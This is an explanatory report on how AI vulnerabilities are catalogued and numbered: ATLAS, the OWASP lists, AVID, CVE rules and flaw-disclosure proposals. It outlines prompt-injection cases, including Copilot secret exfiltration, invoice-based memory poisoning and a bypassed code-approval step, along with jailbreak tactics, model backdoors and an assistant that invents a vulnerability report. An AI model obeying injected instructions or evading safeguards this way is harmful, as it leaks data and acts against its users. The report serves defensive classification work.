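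This method counts applications, so a program with 500 SQL injections counts the same as a program with one. OWASP groups related CWE entries into broader categories and ranks them. Broken access control ranked first, and it includes the shop package's failure to check whose order a customer was viewing. OWASP also surveys practitioners, because tests are slow to reveal new kinds of problem. Researchers have to discover a problem before toolmakers can work out how to test for it.

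The LLM project's records have no comparable denominator. OWASP classified 6,639 records but doesn't know how many LLM applications were running without trouble. Prompt injections could become twice as common in the records because twice as many companies had connected a model to their email.

### The list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications, in which a model plans and carries out tasks with tools such as email or a web browser. According to the Invicti article, the LLM list covers models used as components of an application, while the agentic list covers models that act on their own, keep a memory between sessions and can trigger actions in other systems.

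The agentic list divides some of the same risks more finely. According to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, the list includes goal hijacking, tool misuse, privilege abuse, memory poisoning and rogue agents. Tool misuse and privilege abuse overlap with excessive agency on the LLM list, and goal hijacking often results from prompt injection.

Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a hidden instruction for a company's purchasing agent to remember a new bank account for the supplier. The agent saves the account number and pays the next three invoices into it. On the LLM list this is prompt injection, which since 2026 has explicitly covered instructions that persist in memory. On the agentic list it is goal hijacking and memory poisoning. OWASP designed the lists to be used together, and their 20 combined entries describe fewer than 20 separate risks.

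### What the entries are for and what they leave out

ATLAS helps people plan tests and decide what to monitor. Cunningham and Dotter's project, for instance, produced scenarios in which testers imitate a prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The testers need to know what attackers try, and the same technique applies to whichever model the organisation uses.

An OWASP entry helps a development team decide what to work on first. OWASP (2026) aims the list at developers, practitioners and security teams, and a ranking of ten is short enough to suit people who have a limited budget and cannot study 101 techniques.

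Neither an ATLAS technique nor an OWASP risk includes an affected product, a range of versions or a fix. Suppose an administrator runs version 3.2 of an email assistant and hears that it is open to prompt injection. The administrator can use the ATLAS and OWASP entries to learn what prompt injection is and find possible defences, but not to check whether version 3.2 has this particular problem or whether version 3.3 fixes it. An ATLAS case study may name the attacked product, but its purpose is to record the attacker's steps, and its mitigations are general measures such as restricting what a model can do.

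Techniques and risks also can't be marked as fixed the way a patched vulnerability can. If a company blocks one way of carrying out a technique, attackers may use another. Strom and colleagues warn that defenders cannot know all these variations in advance, and they advise against treating ATT&CK as a checklist. In their example, a defender watches for a common Windows command that displays network settings, but an intruder gets the same information with a different command. A company that reports covering 90 of ATLAS's 101 techniques may have tested each in only one way.

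Some events fit one catalog but not the other. Invicti gives the example of an assistant that reviews a company's code, invents a vulnerability and files an urgent report about it. An engineer then spends three hours looking for the flaw. This counts as misinformation in the OWASP list, but ATLAS has no good place for it because nobody attacked anything. It also could not receive a CVE ID, since the vulnerability does not exist.

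One event can also fit more than one OWASP heading. Suppose a developer puts a database password in a chatbot's hidden instructions and a user persuades the chatbot to repeat them. This is hidden context exposure, but it also reveals sensitive information. OWASP says hidden context exposure makes other risks worse, so the overlap is deliberate. The overlap does little harm in a list of advice, but two people sorting the same 6,639 records under these headings could produce different totals.

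### One prompt injection in both catalogs

Wiz's *OWASP LLM top 10* describes an attack on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, that researchers demonstrated before Microsoft patched the flaw in May 2025. Text from an outsider caused Copilot to include secrets in the markdown, a formatting code, of its answer. The program displaying the answer then sent the secrets out when it processed the markdown, without the victim clicking on anything.

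The attack fits several entries in each catalog:

| Part of the attack | ATLAS technique | OWASP risk in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot follows an outsider's instructions | LLM prompt injection (AML.T0051) | 1. Prompt injection |
| Copilot puts secrets in its answer | LLM data leakage (AML.T0057), if the analyst lists it separately | 2. Sensitive information disclosure |
| The program displaying the answer sends them out | LLM response rendering (AML.T0077) | 10. Improper output handling |

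An analyst could list two or three ATLAS techniques, depending on whether they list data leakage separately from response rendering. The response rendering technique already covers using a displayed answer to take data out, but ATLAS follows ATT&CK's model, and ATT&CK's guidance allows several techniques for the same behavior when they capture different aspects of it. An analyst might also add OWASP's excessive agency risk if Copilot had access to more files than it needed.

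Adding up the entries would count one attack as five or six "problems", most of them the same events under two names. The two prompt injection entries overlap but don't match exactly, because OWASP includes jailbreaks under prompt injection, while ATLAS has a separate technique for them. OWASP's sensitive information disclosure entry is broader than any of the three ATLAS techniques because it includes accidental leaks.

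The catalogs' totals cannot be added together either, because the 111 entries (101 techniques and ten risks) would include prompt injection at least twice. Including ATT&CK would add more duplicates, because ATLAS borrowed some of its techniques from ATT&CK and, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), ATT&CK's October release has new techniques focused on AI. OWASP publishes an appendix that maps its ten risks to ATLAS, ATT&CK, CWE and six other frameworks. Readers can use it to find related techniques or weaknesses, but linked entries do not necessarily cover the same thing.

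Microsoft's patch stopped the attack on Copilot but removed no entry from either catalog, because attackers can still use the same techniques on other products and developers still face the same risks.

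## Failure reports and numbered jailbreaks: AVID and similar databases

ATLAS and OWASP describe what can go wrong with AI systems in general. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a project of the US nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, records failures of particular systems, with evidence. Its basic unit is the failure report. AVID's founders planned to group related reports into a second kind of record, called a vulnerability, but AVID has grouped very few reports this way.

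### Reports and vulnerabilities

According to AVID's *Database*, a report describes one occurrence of a failure, and a vulnerability describes a failure that recurs. Suppose five people separately test a hiring assistant, and each finds that it ranks women below equally qualified men. Each finding would be a separate report, and one vulnerability record would cover all five, along with any later reports of the same failure.

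When AVID launched with 13 vulnerabilities and 5 reports, its founders compared the vulnerabilities to CVE entries. The comparison is loose, because a hiring assistant can treat women unfairly without anyone attacking it.

AVID sorts reports into four types by how much quantitative evidence they contain:

| Type | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Issue | A qualitative judgment from one sample or a handful |
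| Advisory | A qualitative judgment from several incidents |
| Measurement | A quantitative test, with data and a metric |
| Detection | A measurement that is critical according to a threshold or statistical test |

Only five reports are Detections, and all of them date from 2022.

### One record of each kind

The vulnerability record AVID-2022-V001 is about BERT, an early language model from Google (AVID, 2022). The report AVID-2026-R0105 is about a jailbreak of DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator (AVID, 2026).

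| Field | Vulnerability AVID-2022-V001 | Report AVID-2026-R0105 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Gender bias when BERT completes sentences | Jailbreak of DALL-E 3, with the name of the tactic |
| Details | The bias perpetuates negative stereotypes of women | A short account of how the tactic gets past the content filter |
| Reports | Two, both Detections | No such field |
| Classification | Ethics; group fairness (E0101); evaluation stage (L05) | Two techniques from another organisation's jailbreak taxonomy |
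| Affected artifact | Model: bert-base-uncased; deployer: Hugging Face; developer: blank | System: DALL-E 3 |
| Class or type | LLM evaluation | Issue |
| Impact | No such field | Level 1, minimal risk |
| Credits | Two people | One person |
| Date | Published 23 December 2022 | Reported 19 February 2026 |
| Version | 0.1 | 0.3.3 |

Both records also have a field for references. The version number apparently belongs to AVID's data format, not to the model.

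One of the two reports behind the BERT record scored the model's sentence completions with the HONEST metric, and the other used the WinoBias data set to look for stereotypes about professions. AVID grouped them because both found gender bias in the same model. A second model with a similar bias, xlm-roberta-base, has its own vulnerability record. In these two cases a vulnerability record covers one kind of failure in one model, although AVID could equally have treated "gender bias in sentence completion" as a single vulnerability that recurs across models.

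The DALL-E 3 report has no field for a fix and doesn't specify a version of the system. OpenAI can change DALL-E 3 without renaming it, so a reader cannot tell from the report whether the jailbreak still works.

The jailbreak taxonomy and impact score in this report come from 0DIN, a program started by Mozilla that pays people for finding flaws in generative AI. Its taxonomy places this jailbreak under two techniques, so anyone who adds up the techniques across reports will count it twice.

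### Why AVID includes bias

OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes two views of AVID's own taxonomy. The effect view, for auditors, divides failures into security, ethics and performance. The lifecycle view, for developers, sorts them by stage of development. The BERT record has a code from each view, E0101 for effect and L05 for lifecycle.

The BERT record wouldn't fit in CVE, because a model that links certain jobs with men doesn't give an attacker anything or violate a security policy. AVID set out to cover unintentional failures as well as attacks, which also distinguishes it from ATLAS. The performance failures it records include ChatGPT attributing papers to the wrong authors.

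AVID's wide scope also reflects an early plan, set out in its *Introduction*, to connect the National Vulnerability Database, the ATLAS case studies and records of harmful incidents. Its vulnerability records therefore range from attacks on malware detectors to Facebook's mistranslation of "good morning" as "attack them", which led to an arrest.

Majumdar, in *What's New in AVID*, explains that in 2026 the database narrowed its scope to general-purpose AI, such as language models, the tools for building on them, and agents. Older records remain as legacy entries. AVID also made its own taxonomy one of several that people can apply to a record, because security teams, policy teams and engineers classify failures differently. This is convenient for each group, but it makes totals by category unreliable. For example, the DALL-E 3 report has no code from AVID's taxonomy, so a count of reports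 under "security" would miss it.

### What makes up AVID's total

AVID lists 740 reports and 39 vulnerabilities. The latest report is dated 17 March 2026, and Majumdar planned a new release every week or two, so the number of reports may have risen since. The report numbering has gaps, so adding up the highest serial number for each year would overstate the total as 752.

Judging by their titles, the reports came from these sources:

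| Source of the report | Reports |
|---|---|
| One garak probe run on one model | 511 |
| An existing CVE record | 93 |
| Individual jailbreaks and prompt injections, mainly from 0DIN | 66 |
| One benchmark run on one model | 30 |
| Other findings | 40 |
| **Total** | **740** |

Garak is a program that tests language models for security and safety problems. Each of its probes sends prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure. AVID has reports for 88 probes on each of five models and for 71 of the same probes on a sixth. Anyone who runs all 88 probes on a seventh model can add 88 more reports in an afternoon.

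AVID's 511 reports would become 88 if each probe had one report covering every model, or six if each model had one report covering every probe. Fifteen of the 88 probes differ mainly in how they encode the text they send, and another list might treat those as one test.

A garak report doesn't necessarily mean the model did badly, either. These reports are Measurements, which need a metric but no threshold, and their titles state only that someone evaluated the model with a particular probe. The 511 is therefore better understood as a count of tests than of flaws.

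AVID uses a different unit, the tactic, for many of the jailbreaks from 0DIN. For example, report AVID-2026-R0061 covers one tactic that worked on several models and lists a test score for each (AVID, 2026). The total number of reports would be very different if AVID's editors had grouped garak's results this way or split the jailbreaks by model.

The 93 reports based on CVE records cover flaws that CVE has already counted. Two of them, R0241 and R0243, have the same title but cite different CVE IDs. Somebody may have copied the wrong title, or the two CVE records may describe closely related flaws.

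AVID's editors have hardly ever grouped reports into vulnerabilities. Eight reports from 2022 and 2023 appear to correspond to six vulnerability records. Two pairs of reports each share a record, and the other four have one each. The remaining 33 vulnerability records have no matching reports in the list. Some of these records describe single events, such as a self-driving Uber car killing a pedestrian in Arizona, and so hardly fit the definition of a recurring failure.

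AVID has stopped creating vulnerability records, so none of the 732 reports from 2025 and 2026 is grouped under a new one. Majumdar says this is because people in the field have not agreed on what an AI vulnerability is. That is a sensible reason to wait, but it leaves nobody responsible for deciding which of the 732 reports describe the same problem.

### How many bad outputs make a flaw

In *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024) propose defining a flaw as any unexpected model behavior "outside of the defined intent and scope of the model design". They also argue that a problem in a machine-learning model must meet a statistical threshold, because people expect these models to make some mistakes.

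Their example is a spam filter. A user who reports one junk email in the inbox has found a one-off error, within the filter's normal error rate. Even thousands of missed emails may only call for routine retraining. An error is systematic when something in the model or its training data makes the filter fail repeatedly on a certain kind of input.

The proposal has no single threshold for all models. Developers would state what a model is for and how well it should perform in a model card, a document published with the model. One of the sample statements is for a malware detector that wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless files. Suppose a tester gives this detector 10,000 harmless files chosen at random:

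- Expected false alarms = 10,000 × 0.001 = 10
- Standard deviation = √(10,000 × 0.001 × 0.999) ≈ 3.2

Twelve false alarms would be unremarkable, but thirty would be more than six standard deviations above the expected number. That is very hard to explain by chance, so the detector would have a flaw. If another tester submits 30 false alarms without saying how many files were tested, readers can conclude very little, because 30 out of 100,000 files would be a lower false alarm rate than the developer promised.

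Cattell and colleagues allow exceptions for outputs so unacceptable to a developer that one is enough. They also consider a report valuable if it gives an easy way to get past a spam filter, even though a report of many missed emails may not be.

Attackers don't choose jailbreak prompts at random. A prompt that defeats a model's safeguards nine times out of ten is a serious problem even if it makes up a millionth of ordinary traffic and barely affects the overall error rate. The sensible test is to repeat the attacker's method and measure how often it works. Someone still has to decide what success rate is too high, and a model card with only a general commitment to refuse harmful requests doesn't include a threshold.

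Each accepted report would get an entry in a new list, Common Flaws and Exposures, modelled on CVE. If a developer rejected a report, the person who submitted it could appeal to an independent panel. The panel could ask the developer for data that outsiders don't have, for example to check whether the submitted examples were representative.

Since the model card sets the standard, the same behavior can count as a flaw in one model but not in another. A developer could exploit this by promising very little. As a partial remedy, Cattell and colleagues suggest treating widespread uses of a general-purpose model as within its scope even if the developer did not list them.

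An earlier version of the proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (Cattell and Ghosh, 2024), also covers failures that several models share. It separates errors that better training data could correct from "model design failures", which affect all models of a similar type and may have no known solution. Many jailbreaks resemble model design failures in that they work on several companies' models. A list that counted flaws against each model card would give such a failure a separate number for each affected model.

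### The trial at DEF CON

The proposal was tested publicly in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people took part and submitted 200 flaw reports about OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The organisers gave OLMo a model card with deliberately unachievable claims. They paid out $7,400 of the $10,000 they had offered in prizes.

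The system logged every prompt and output, so participants could not make the model look worse by hiding its good answers. The logs also gave the judges the total number of outputs to compare failures against, a figure that reports of AI failures usually lack.

Most reports failed at the first stage of review. The most common reason was that the report gave another example of a known kind of failure without showing that it was systematic. The judges then introduced a $50 prize for interesting single prompts and kept a $500 prize for systematic failures. People submitted so many single-prompt jailbreaks that, at the end of the first day, the judges stopped paying for them unless they revealed a more general failure.

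The change frustrated one security engineer who had relied on single prompts. After several discussions with the judges, he produced broader demonstrations that won two $500 prizes and a $1,000 bonus. The trial showed that people can learn to meet a higher standard of evidence, at least with judges in the room to help. It did not produce a numerical threshold that another organisation could adopt, because the judges adjusted their criteria during the trial.

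The trial also showed that one cause can produce many reports. OLMo worked with a separate filter called WildGuard. When the filter detected a harmful request, the organisers' setup asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a guaranteed refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and McGregor and colleagues found that many of the reports reflected this setting directly or indirectly. The participants couldn't recognise the shared cause because they didn't know how the filter worked.

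Another participant got OLMo to give legal advice, some of it wrong. The model card could be read as supporting this use, so the wrong advice counted as a valid flaw. The judges then added a statement to the card that OLMo was not for legal advice. The same answers would no longer violate the card, even though the model had not changed. The number of flaws counted this way can fall because a developer improves the model or because the card supports fewer uses.

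### A shared form for flaw reports

AI companies have not adopted Common Flaws and Exposures as a shared list, and later work has focused on collecting reports. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI problems, including those of AVID, OpenAI, Anthropic and MITRE ATLAS. Their forms had between 7 and 53 fields and used incompatible categories. Someone who finds a problem in several companies' models has to report it to each company separately, and there is little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors.

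After consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations, Longpre and colleagues built a single form that can send a report to several developers and databases. The form has up to 30 fields, six of them required. It opens with questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The form directs reports of such material to the proper authorities because even possessing the evidence may be illegal.

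The form accepts every kind of flaw, a principle *FLARE-AI* takes from 2025 work by Longpre and others. Its definition of a flaw includes conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit safety or security policy. This is close to CVE's definition of a vulnerability but much broader. It has no statistical threshold, so a single bad output could be reportable even if it isn't a flaw by the standard of Cattell and colleagues. A registry can combine the two approaches by collecting reports through an open form and using a stricter test to decide which ones deserve an entry.

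A shared form should save people from retyping the same report for each database. It could also make duplicate entries more common, because each database that receives the report may give it a different number.

### Databases that number jailbreaks

Some databases give jailbreaks their own identifiers. One is the LM Security Database from Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications. Its entry *Cybersecurity Obfuscation Jailbreak* carries a notice that the identifier is for internal research and is not an official CVE ID.

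This entry summarises one technique from one research paper. It lists the paper's success rates as 88.4 percent against Google Gemini, 65.4 percent against ChatGPT and 17.4 percent against Claude. The affected-models field is empty because the paper did not specify versions. Promptfoo does not rate the entry's severity and notes that nobody has documented an independent reproduction.

The entry covers three products, so it does not represent a single affected product. It could represent either the technique or the paper, since the paper introduced only one technique. The related entries that Promptfoo links to are also named after techniques, which slightly favours the technique. If a paper introduced three techniques, the number of entries it received would show whether each entry represents a technique or a paper.

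Mend.io, a software security company, also numbers jailbreaks in its vulnerability database. Its entry *MAI-2024-0044* (2026) describes a technique that uses unusual text formats against language models in general. The entry doesn't name a product, but it has CVSS severity scores of 6.9 out of 10 under version 4 and 5.4 under version 3.

These scores are hard to interpret. A CVSS score depends partly on how much an attack harms the confidentiality and integrity of the vulnerable system. That harm would differ between a model with no access to private data and an assistant connected to a company's files, and *MAI-2024-0044* doesn't specify either. The score also makes the technique look like a vulnerability in a product, although the technique has no affected version and no patch.

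MITRE's *Explore AI Supply Chain Risk with the AI Risk Database*, a tool for checking publicly available models, uses a third arrangement. One of its reports covers a single jailbreak technique on a single model, Falcon-40b-instruct. If the technique worked on ten models, this arrangement could produce ten reports, whereas an entry like Mend's would remain one.

Duplicates across these databases are easy to find. 0DIN's *Multiple Model Guardrail Jailbreak via "Hex Recipe Book" Tactic* has the same title as AVID-2026-R0060, and AVID imports results from 0DIN, so the two identifiers almost certainly refer to one jailbreak. 0DIN has also released a related probe for garak. If someone runs that probe on six models and submits the results to AVID in the usual way, AVID will gain six more reports of much the same attack.

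### Counting harmful events

The AI Incident Database uses yet another unit, the event. It collects news reports about harm involving AI and groups those about the same event under one incident number. Heavy coverage of one event therefore doesn't inflate the total, but an event that no journalist covers may never enter the database.

McGregor and colleagues discuss two of its entries, incidents 541 and 623, in which lawyers filed court documents citing cases that a language model had invented. One involved ChatGPT and the other Google Bard. The failure was essentially the same, but the database lists two incidents because it happened in two separate legal cases. If ten more lawyers made this mistake with ChatGPT in separate cases, the database would list ten more incidents, even though the model's behavior had not changed.

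Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. If a researcher jailbreaks a model in a laboratory and tells only its developer, the jailbreak could therefore be an AVID report but would not normally be an incident.

Suppose a paper introduces two jailbreak techniques and shows that both work on three models. Two later papers repeat one of the techniques on the same models. Someone then uses that technique to cause harm, and five newspapers cover the story.

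| Unit | Count |
|---|---|
| Research paper | 3 |
| Technique | 2 |
| Technique on a model | 6 |
| Harmful event | 1 |
| News report | 5 |

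## Which flaws in AI products receive CVE IDs

AI products regularly receive CVE IDs, mostly for flaws in the software around a model. The CVE Program's rules don't limit IDs to those flaws. Rule 4.2.3 forbids CNAs from using the type of technology as "the sole basis" for deciding whether to assign an ID, and its examples include artificial intelligence, machine learning and cloud services.

Version 4.0 of the rules for CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), released in 2024, bars CNAs from rejecting a report merely because the product contains a language model. Semgrep lists this among that version's three biggest changes. A CNA can still refuse an ID if it decides that the model's behavior violated no security policy.

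### Loading and running a model

A model's parameters come in a file, and some file formats, such as Python's built-in pickle, can also contain code that runs when the file is opened. An attacker can publish a pickle file that looks like a useful model but takes over the computer of anyone who loads it. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* attributes such attacks to the format and the loading software, because converting the model to a safe format removes the danger.

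PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, has a restricted loading mode meant to stop files from running code. CVE-2025-32434 covers a bypass of this mode, which PyTorch's developers fixed in version 2.6.0. This was an easy case for CVE because PyTorch offered a protection that failed in specific versions. If a user had loaded a malicious file without the restriction, a CNA would first have had to decide whether the fault lay with PyTorch or with the user for ignoring a well-known danger.

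Other flaws are in serving frameworks, the programs that keep a model running and pass requests to it. Keller's *No CVE, no problem* gives the example of NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, whose bugs received ordinary CVE entries and patches. An attacker could combine three of them (CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334) to take over a server, and release 25.07 fixed all three. These flaws don't depend on what a model has learned, so they would be just as serious on a server running a weather model.

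### Prompt injections that received IDs

CNAs have also assigned IDs to prompt injections, usually when the attack gave someone access to data or let them run code. The table compares three of these with the two cases above and an older attack on an email filter. Most of the policies in the table are implicit.

| CVE ID | Product | Policy violated | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32434 | PyTorch | A file loaded in restricted mode cannot run code | Version 2.6.0 |
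| CVE-2025-23319 and two others | Triton Inference Server | Outsiders cannot control the server | Release 25.07 |
| CVE-2024-3303 | GitLab | Only authorised people can read a private issue | Versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 |
| CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Outsiders cannot read an organisation's data | Microsoft changed its own service |
| CVE-2026-78379 | Amazon Strands Agents Tools | Code runs only after a person consents | Version 0.8.5 |
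| CVE-2019-20634 | Proofpoint Email Protection | Senders cannot tune harmful mail to pass the filter | None named in the description |

GitLab is a platform where companies store and discuss their code, and an issue is a ticket for a bug or a task. According to the record that CIRCL reproduces, an attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. The record lists the affected versions of GitLab but no language model. Both of its links lead to restricted pages, so outsiders can't learn from them what GitLab changed.

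CVE-2025-32711 covers the Copilot attack in which displaying an answer leaked secrets. Microsoft fixed its service without requiring customers to install anything. A GitLab administrator can check a server's version number against the CVE record to see whether the server is still vulnerable, but a Copilot customer has to rely on Microsoft's statement that the flaw is fixed.

Strands Agents Tools lets AI agents take actions such as running Python code, and it was supposed to ask a person for approval before running code. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a crafted prompt could skip this step by using one tool to pass a setting to another. A software update can enforce the approval step even if the model remains just as vulnerable to prompt injection.

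A prompt injection can also be the first step in a chain of weaknesses. CVE Find's *CWE-1427 Detail* describes CVE-2024-5565, a flaw in a library that uses a language model to write database queries and charts. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the library run arbitrary Python code instead of the code for a chart. The flaw has one CVE ID but two CWE entries, one for prompt injection and one for code injection.

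Salesforce assigned two CVE IDs to prompt injections in one product, Anypoint Code Builder. One flaw allowed code injection, and Salesforce fixed it in version 1.11.6. The other allowed changes to configuration files, and Salesforce fixed it in version 1.12.1. Both records cite the same CWE entry, but Salesforce evidently treated the flaws as separate vulnerabilities. The separate fixes are consistent with the test of independent fixability.

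It is less clear what to repair in Windsurf, an AI code editor. The security company Tenable assigned CVE-2025-36730 after finding that the editor could follow instructions hidden in a file's name. The editor added the file name to the user's prompt, and the model treated it as an instruction. Windsurf's developers could change how the editor builds prompts, or they could use a model that is better at ignoring such text. The record lists Windsurf 1.10.7 as the affected product, but its description also specifies the model, SWE-1. It lists no fixed version, so it doesn't show whether the flaw was in the editor, the model or both.

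### An early ID for an attack on a deployed model

Proofpoint Email Protection filters spam and harmful messages. In 2019, researchers found that it put its scores in email headers, where outsiders could collect them. The researchers trained a copycat model on those scores, and what they learned from it could help an attacker write harmful emails that the real filter would score more favourably.

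CVE-2019-20634 is an early example of a CVE ID for an attack on a machine-learning model in use. But the affected product in the record is Proofpoint's email service, and the company could have made the attack harder by hiding the filter's scores, without retraining the filter.

A CNA might hesitate to assign an ID for the same report today. Rule 4.1.6 excludes imperfect detection methods, which surely covers a spam filter. But the rule makes an exception for a specific vulnerability in how a product implements the method, and the visible scores might qualify. Because the case also involved an ordinary information leak, its ID is weak support for assigning CVE IDs to a model's mistakes.

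### The working group's playbook

CVE's decision-makers recognised early that CNAs needed more guidance. The program formed an AI Working Group in August 2024, according to Keller. In December, a member of the CVE Board, which approves the program's rules, urged CVE to set limits for AI vulnerabilities before outside organisations did (CVE Board, 2024). By then the working group had 30 members and was preparing a survey on which AI problems should receive IDs.

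The survey produced "surprisingly mixed results", according to the CVE Board (2025) minutes for 22 January. Members had considered specific cases as well as general principles, so they disagreed about more than definitions. The group was also trying to agree on terms, including how a model differs from a system.

The group then began writing a playbook to help CNAs decide which AI flaws should get CVE IDs. The CVE Program (2025) expected the group to review a first draft on 12 May, along with a proposal to tag AI-related CVE records. By late June, the CVE Board (2025) expected the draft in July. The group had also collected a sample of existing AI-related CVEs to discuss with the maintainers of CWE and the CVSS severity scores.

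A draft of the playbook existed by 1 October, when the group briefed the CVE Board (2025). It was for organisations that release products with AI features, and it concentrated on prompt injection and on flaws in loading models. The group held that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. This allows for a vulnerability in a model, but the minutes give no example. Board members asked for precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits, and discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

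The CVE Program does not appear to have published a separate test for deciding whether an AI flaw is a vulnerability. Its August 2026 rules contain none, and its July 2026 forum was about using AI to find flaws in software. Rule 4.4.4 requires the program to consider updating its guidance if a consensus develops on a new kind of vulnerability-like problem, but the survey suggests there was no consensus in early 2025.

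Keller reports an early conclusion by the group that a prompt injection generally should not receive an ID if it only gets past a detection system, but can if it exposes personal data or reveals hidden functions. This agrees with rule 4.1.6 and with most of the cases above. It also means that the same prompt might receive an ID in one product but not in another, depending on what each product lets the model access.

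### NVIDIA's argument against IDs for models

NVIDIA goes further than the working group and argues that a CVE ID for a model is almost always a mistake. It sorts the flaws that people propose for such IDs into three categories:

- Flaws in the software that loads or serves the model, which should have IDs under the name of that software.
- Supply chain problems, such as parameters or training data that someone has tampered with. NVIDIA would mostly handle these by checking where files come from and whether anyone has altered them.
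- Statistical behaviors, such as bias, memorising training data, or giving wrong answers to deliberately altered inputs. NVIDIA does not consider these vulnerabilities under CVE's definition.

NVIDIA's article compares a model to a database. In a blind SQL injection, an attacker sends a series of crafted queries and infers secret data one bit at a time from the responses. The database answers each query correctly, so the flaw is in the application, which lets the attacker's text become part of a query. NVIDIA argues that a model likewise works as designed when it performs inference (produces an output from an input), while the application fails to control who uses the model or to detect hostile inputs.

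NVIDIA proposes two test questions for any suggested ID:

1. Did the model fail at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem unique to this model, so that an ID would help users identify and fix it?

NVIDIA answers no to both questions in nearly every case. If an attacker copied a model by sending it huge numbers of queries, NVIDIA would blame the service for allowing unlimited queries or for returning too much detail, such as the exact probability the model gave to each possible answer. The answer to the second question would also be no, because any model can be copied this way if access to it is unrestricted.

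The exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training. An attacker might add examples that teach an image classifier to mislabel any picture with a hidden mark. The backdoor is in one set of parameters, and an ID could identify the file users should stop using. NVIDIA still considers supply chain checks a better answer in many of these cases.

CVE rule 4.1.8 allows CNAs to recognise a vulnerability in a product that someone has modified to be malicious, but rule 4.1.7 forbids IDs for general-purpose malicious code. If an attacker added a backdoor to a popular model for reading X-rays, a CNA could assign an ID. It would have less reason to do so if the attacker had built a harmful model from the start and given it an attractive name.

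### How well the argument holds up

NVIDIA's summary of the CVE definition omits the second half, which covers violations of a security policy. A model's behavior could violate such a policy, and so meet the full definition, even if the model performed inference exactly as its parameters dictated. "Working as designed" is also ambiguous for a trained model, because the developer designed the training but may not have wanted everything the model learned from it.

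The second test question is stricter than CVE's usual practice. The file-transfer servers that had the same kind of buffer overflow in separate code would each get an ID today. The mistake was common, but each administrator still needed to know whether their own server had it. Someone who runs a model locally similarly needs to know whether their version is vulnerable, particularly if a later version resists an attack that worked on an earlier one.

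NVIDIA's objection is stronger when no version of a product resists the attack. A programmer can write a file-transfer server without the buffer overflow, but nobody can yet guarantee that a language model will never follow a stranger's instructions. If every model received an ID for this flaw, users would learn little from it.

The database comparison is also imperfect. An application can use a database securely because the programmer can send the command and the user's text separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two. Rule 4.2.14 assigns a vulnerability to the product whose functions cannot be used securely, so some prompt injection flaws might belong to the model.

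A defender of NVIDIA's position could answer that developers can use an unreliable model safely by limiting what it can do, as Amazon did by requiring a person's consent before code runs. Such limits work for actions that software can block, but less well when the answer itself is harmful, such as a summary that an attacker has secretly altered. The disagreement is partly about whether containing a model's mistakes counts as using the model securely.

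One of NVIDIA's own remedies also weakens the division. For attacks that extract training data, NVIDIA recommends differential privacy at the system level. Differential privacy limits how much any single record can influence a result, usually by adding random noise. Developers commonly apply it during training, in which case the fix changes the model, and a supplier could release the changed model as a new version.

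AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, which gives the background to Cattell and Ghosh's proposal, reaches the opposite conclusion to NVIDIA's and proposes adapting CVE's process to models. Both agree that CVE currently fits models poorly, so the choice between them depends largely on whether a public list of model flaws would be useful enough to justify the work.

### Why CVE long left out hosted services

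Many of the best-known models run only on their developers' computers. For most of its history, CVE did not cover such services because it concentrated on software that customers install or control. Customers of a hosted service usually have no version to check and no patch to install, and once the provider fixes the service, it is fixed for everyone.

*CVE Unmoored* (Evans, 2025) describes how removing CVE's old technology requirement broadened what could receive an ID and complicated the work of CNAs and researchers. Evans worked on MITRE's CVE team before joining GitHub's Advisory Database.

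In June 2024, Microsoft began publishing CVE records for cloud vulnerabilities that require no user action, and Google later adopted a similar approach. The CVE Board discussed this in December 2024 and was concerned that other CNAs might misunderstand what the program now expected of them.

A CVE record can be useful even when customers have no patch to install. Suppose a hosted assistant exposed its customers' files for two months before the provider fixed the flaw. A hospital that used the assistant would want to examine its logs and might have to notify patients. CVE rule 4.2.2.2 recommends disclosing a vulnerability and assigning it a CVE ID if it could cause significant harm or requires outsiders to assess their risk.

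The provider still has considerable control over whether a flaw receives an ID. Rule 4.2.5 forbids a CNA from assigning an ID to a flaw it doesn't intend to disclose, unless the flaw is already public or is expected to become public. If the provider finds a flaw itself and fixes it quietly, the flaw gets no CVE ID. Rule 4.2.10 advises against assigning IDs to flaws in products that were never publicly available, such as a chatbot that a bank built only for its own staff.

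### What different CNAs accept

Under the CVE policy it published on 20 November 2025, OpenAI generally assigns IDs to vulnerabilities in software it distributes, including those that require users to act, but generally not to server-side issues (OpenAI, 2025). The flaw must also be exploitable and important. OpenAI does not assign IDs for misconfigurations or for fixes that only add another layer of protection.

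OpenAI's CVE policy excludes problems with a model's behavior or content, including jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and ways around the company's usage policies. OpenAI calls these "AI model safety vulnerabilities" and asks people to report them through other channels. The policy doesn't list prompt injection as an example of these problems. A prompt injection that stole files through a program on a user's computer could therefore qualify for a CVE ID, although the same attack on ChatGPT's servers probably would not.

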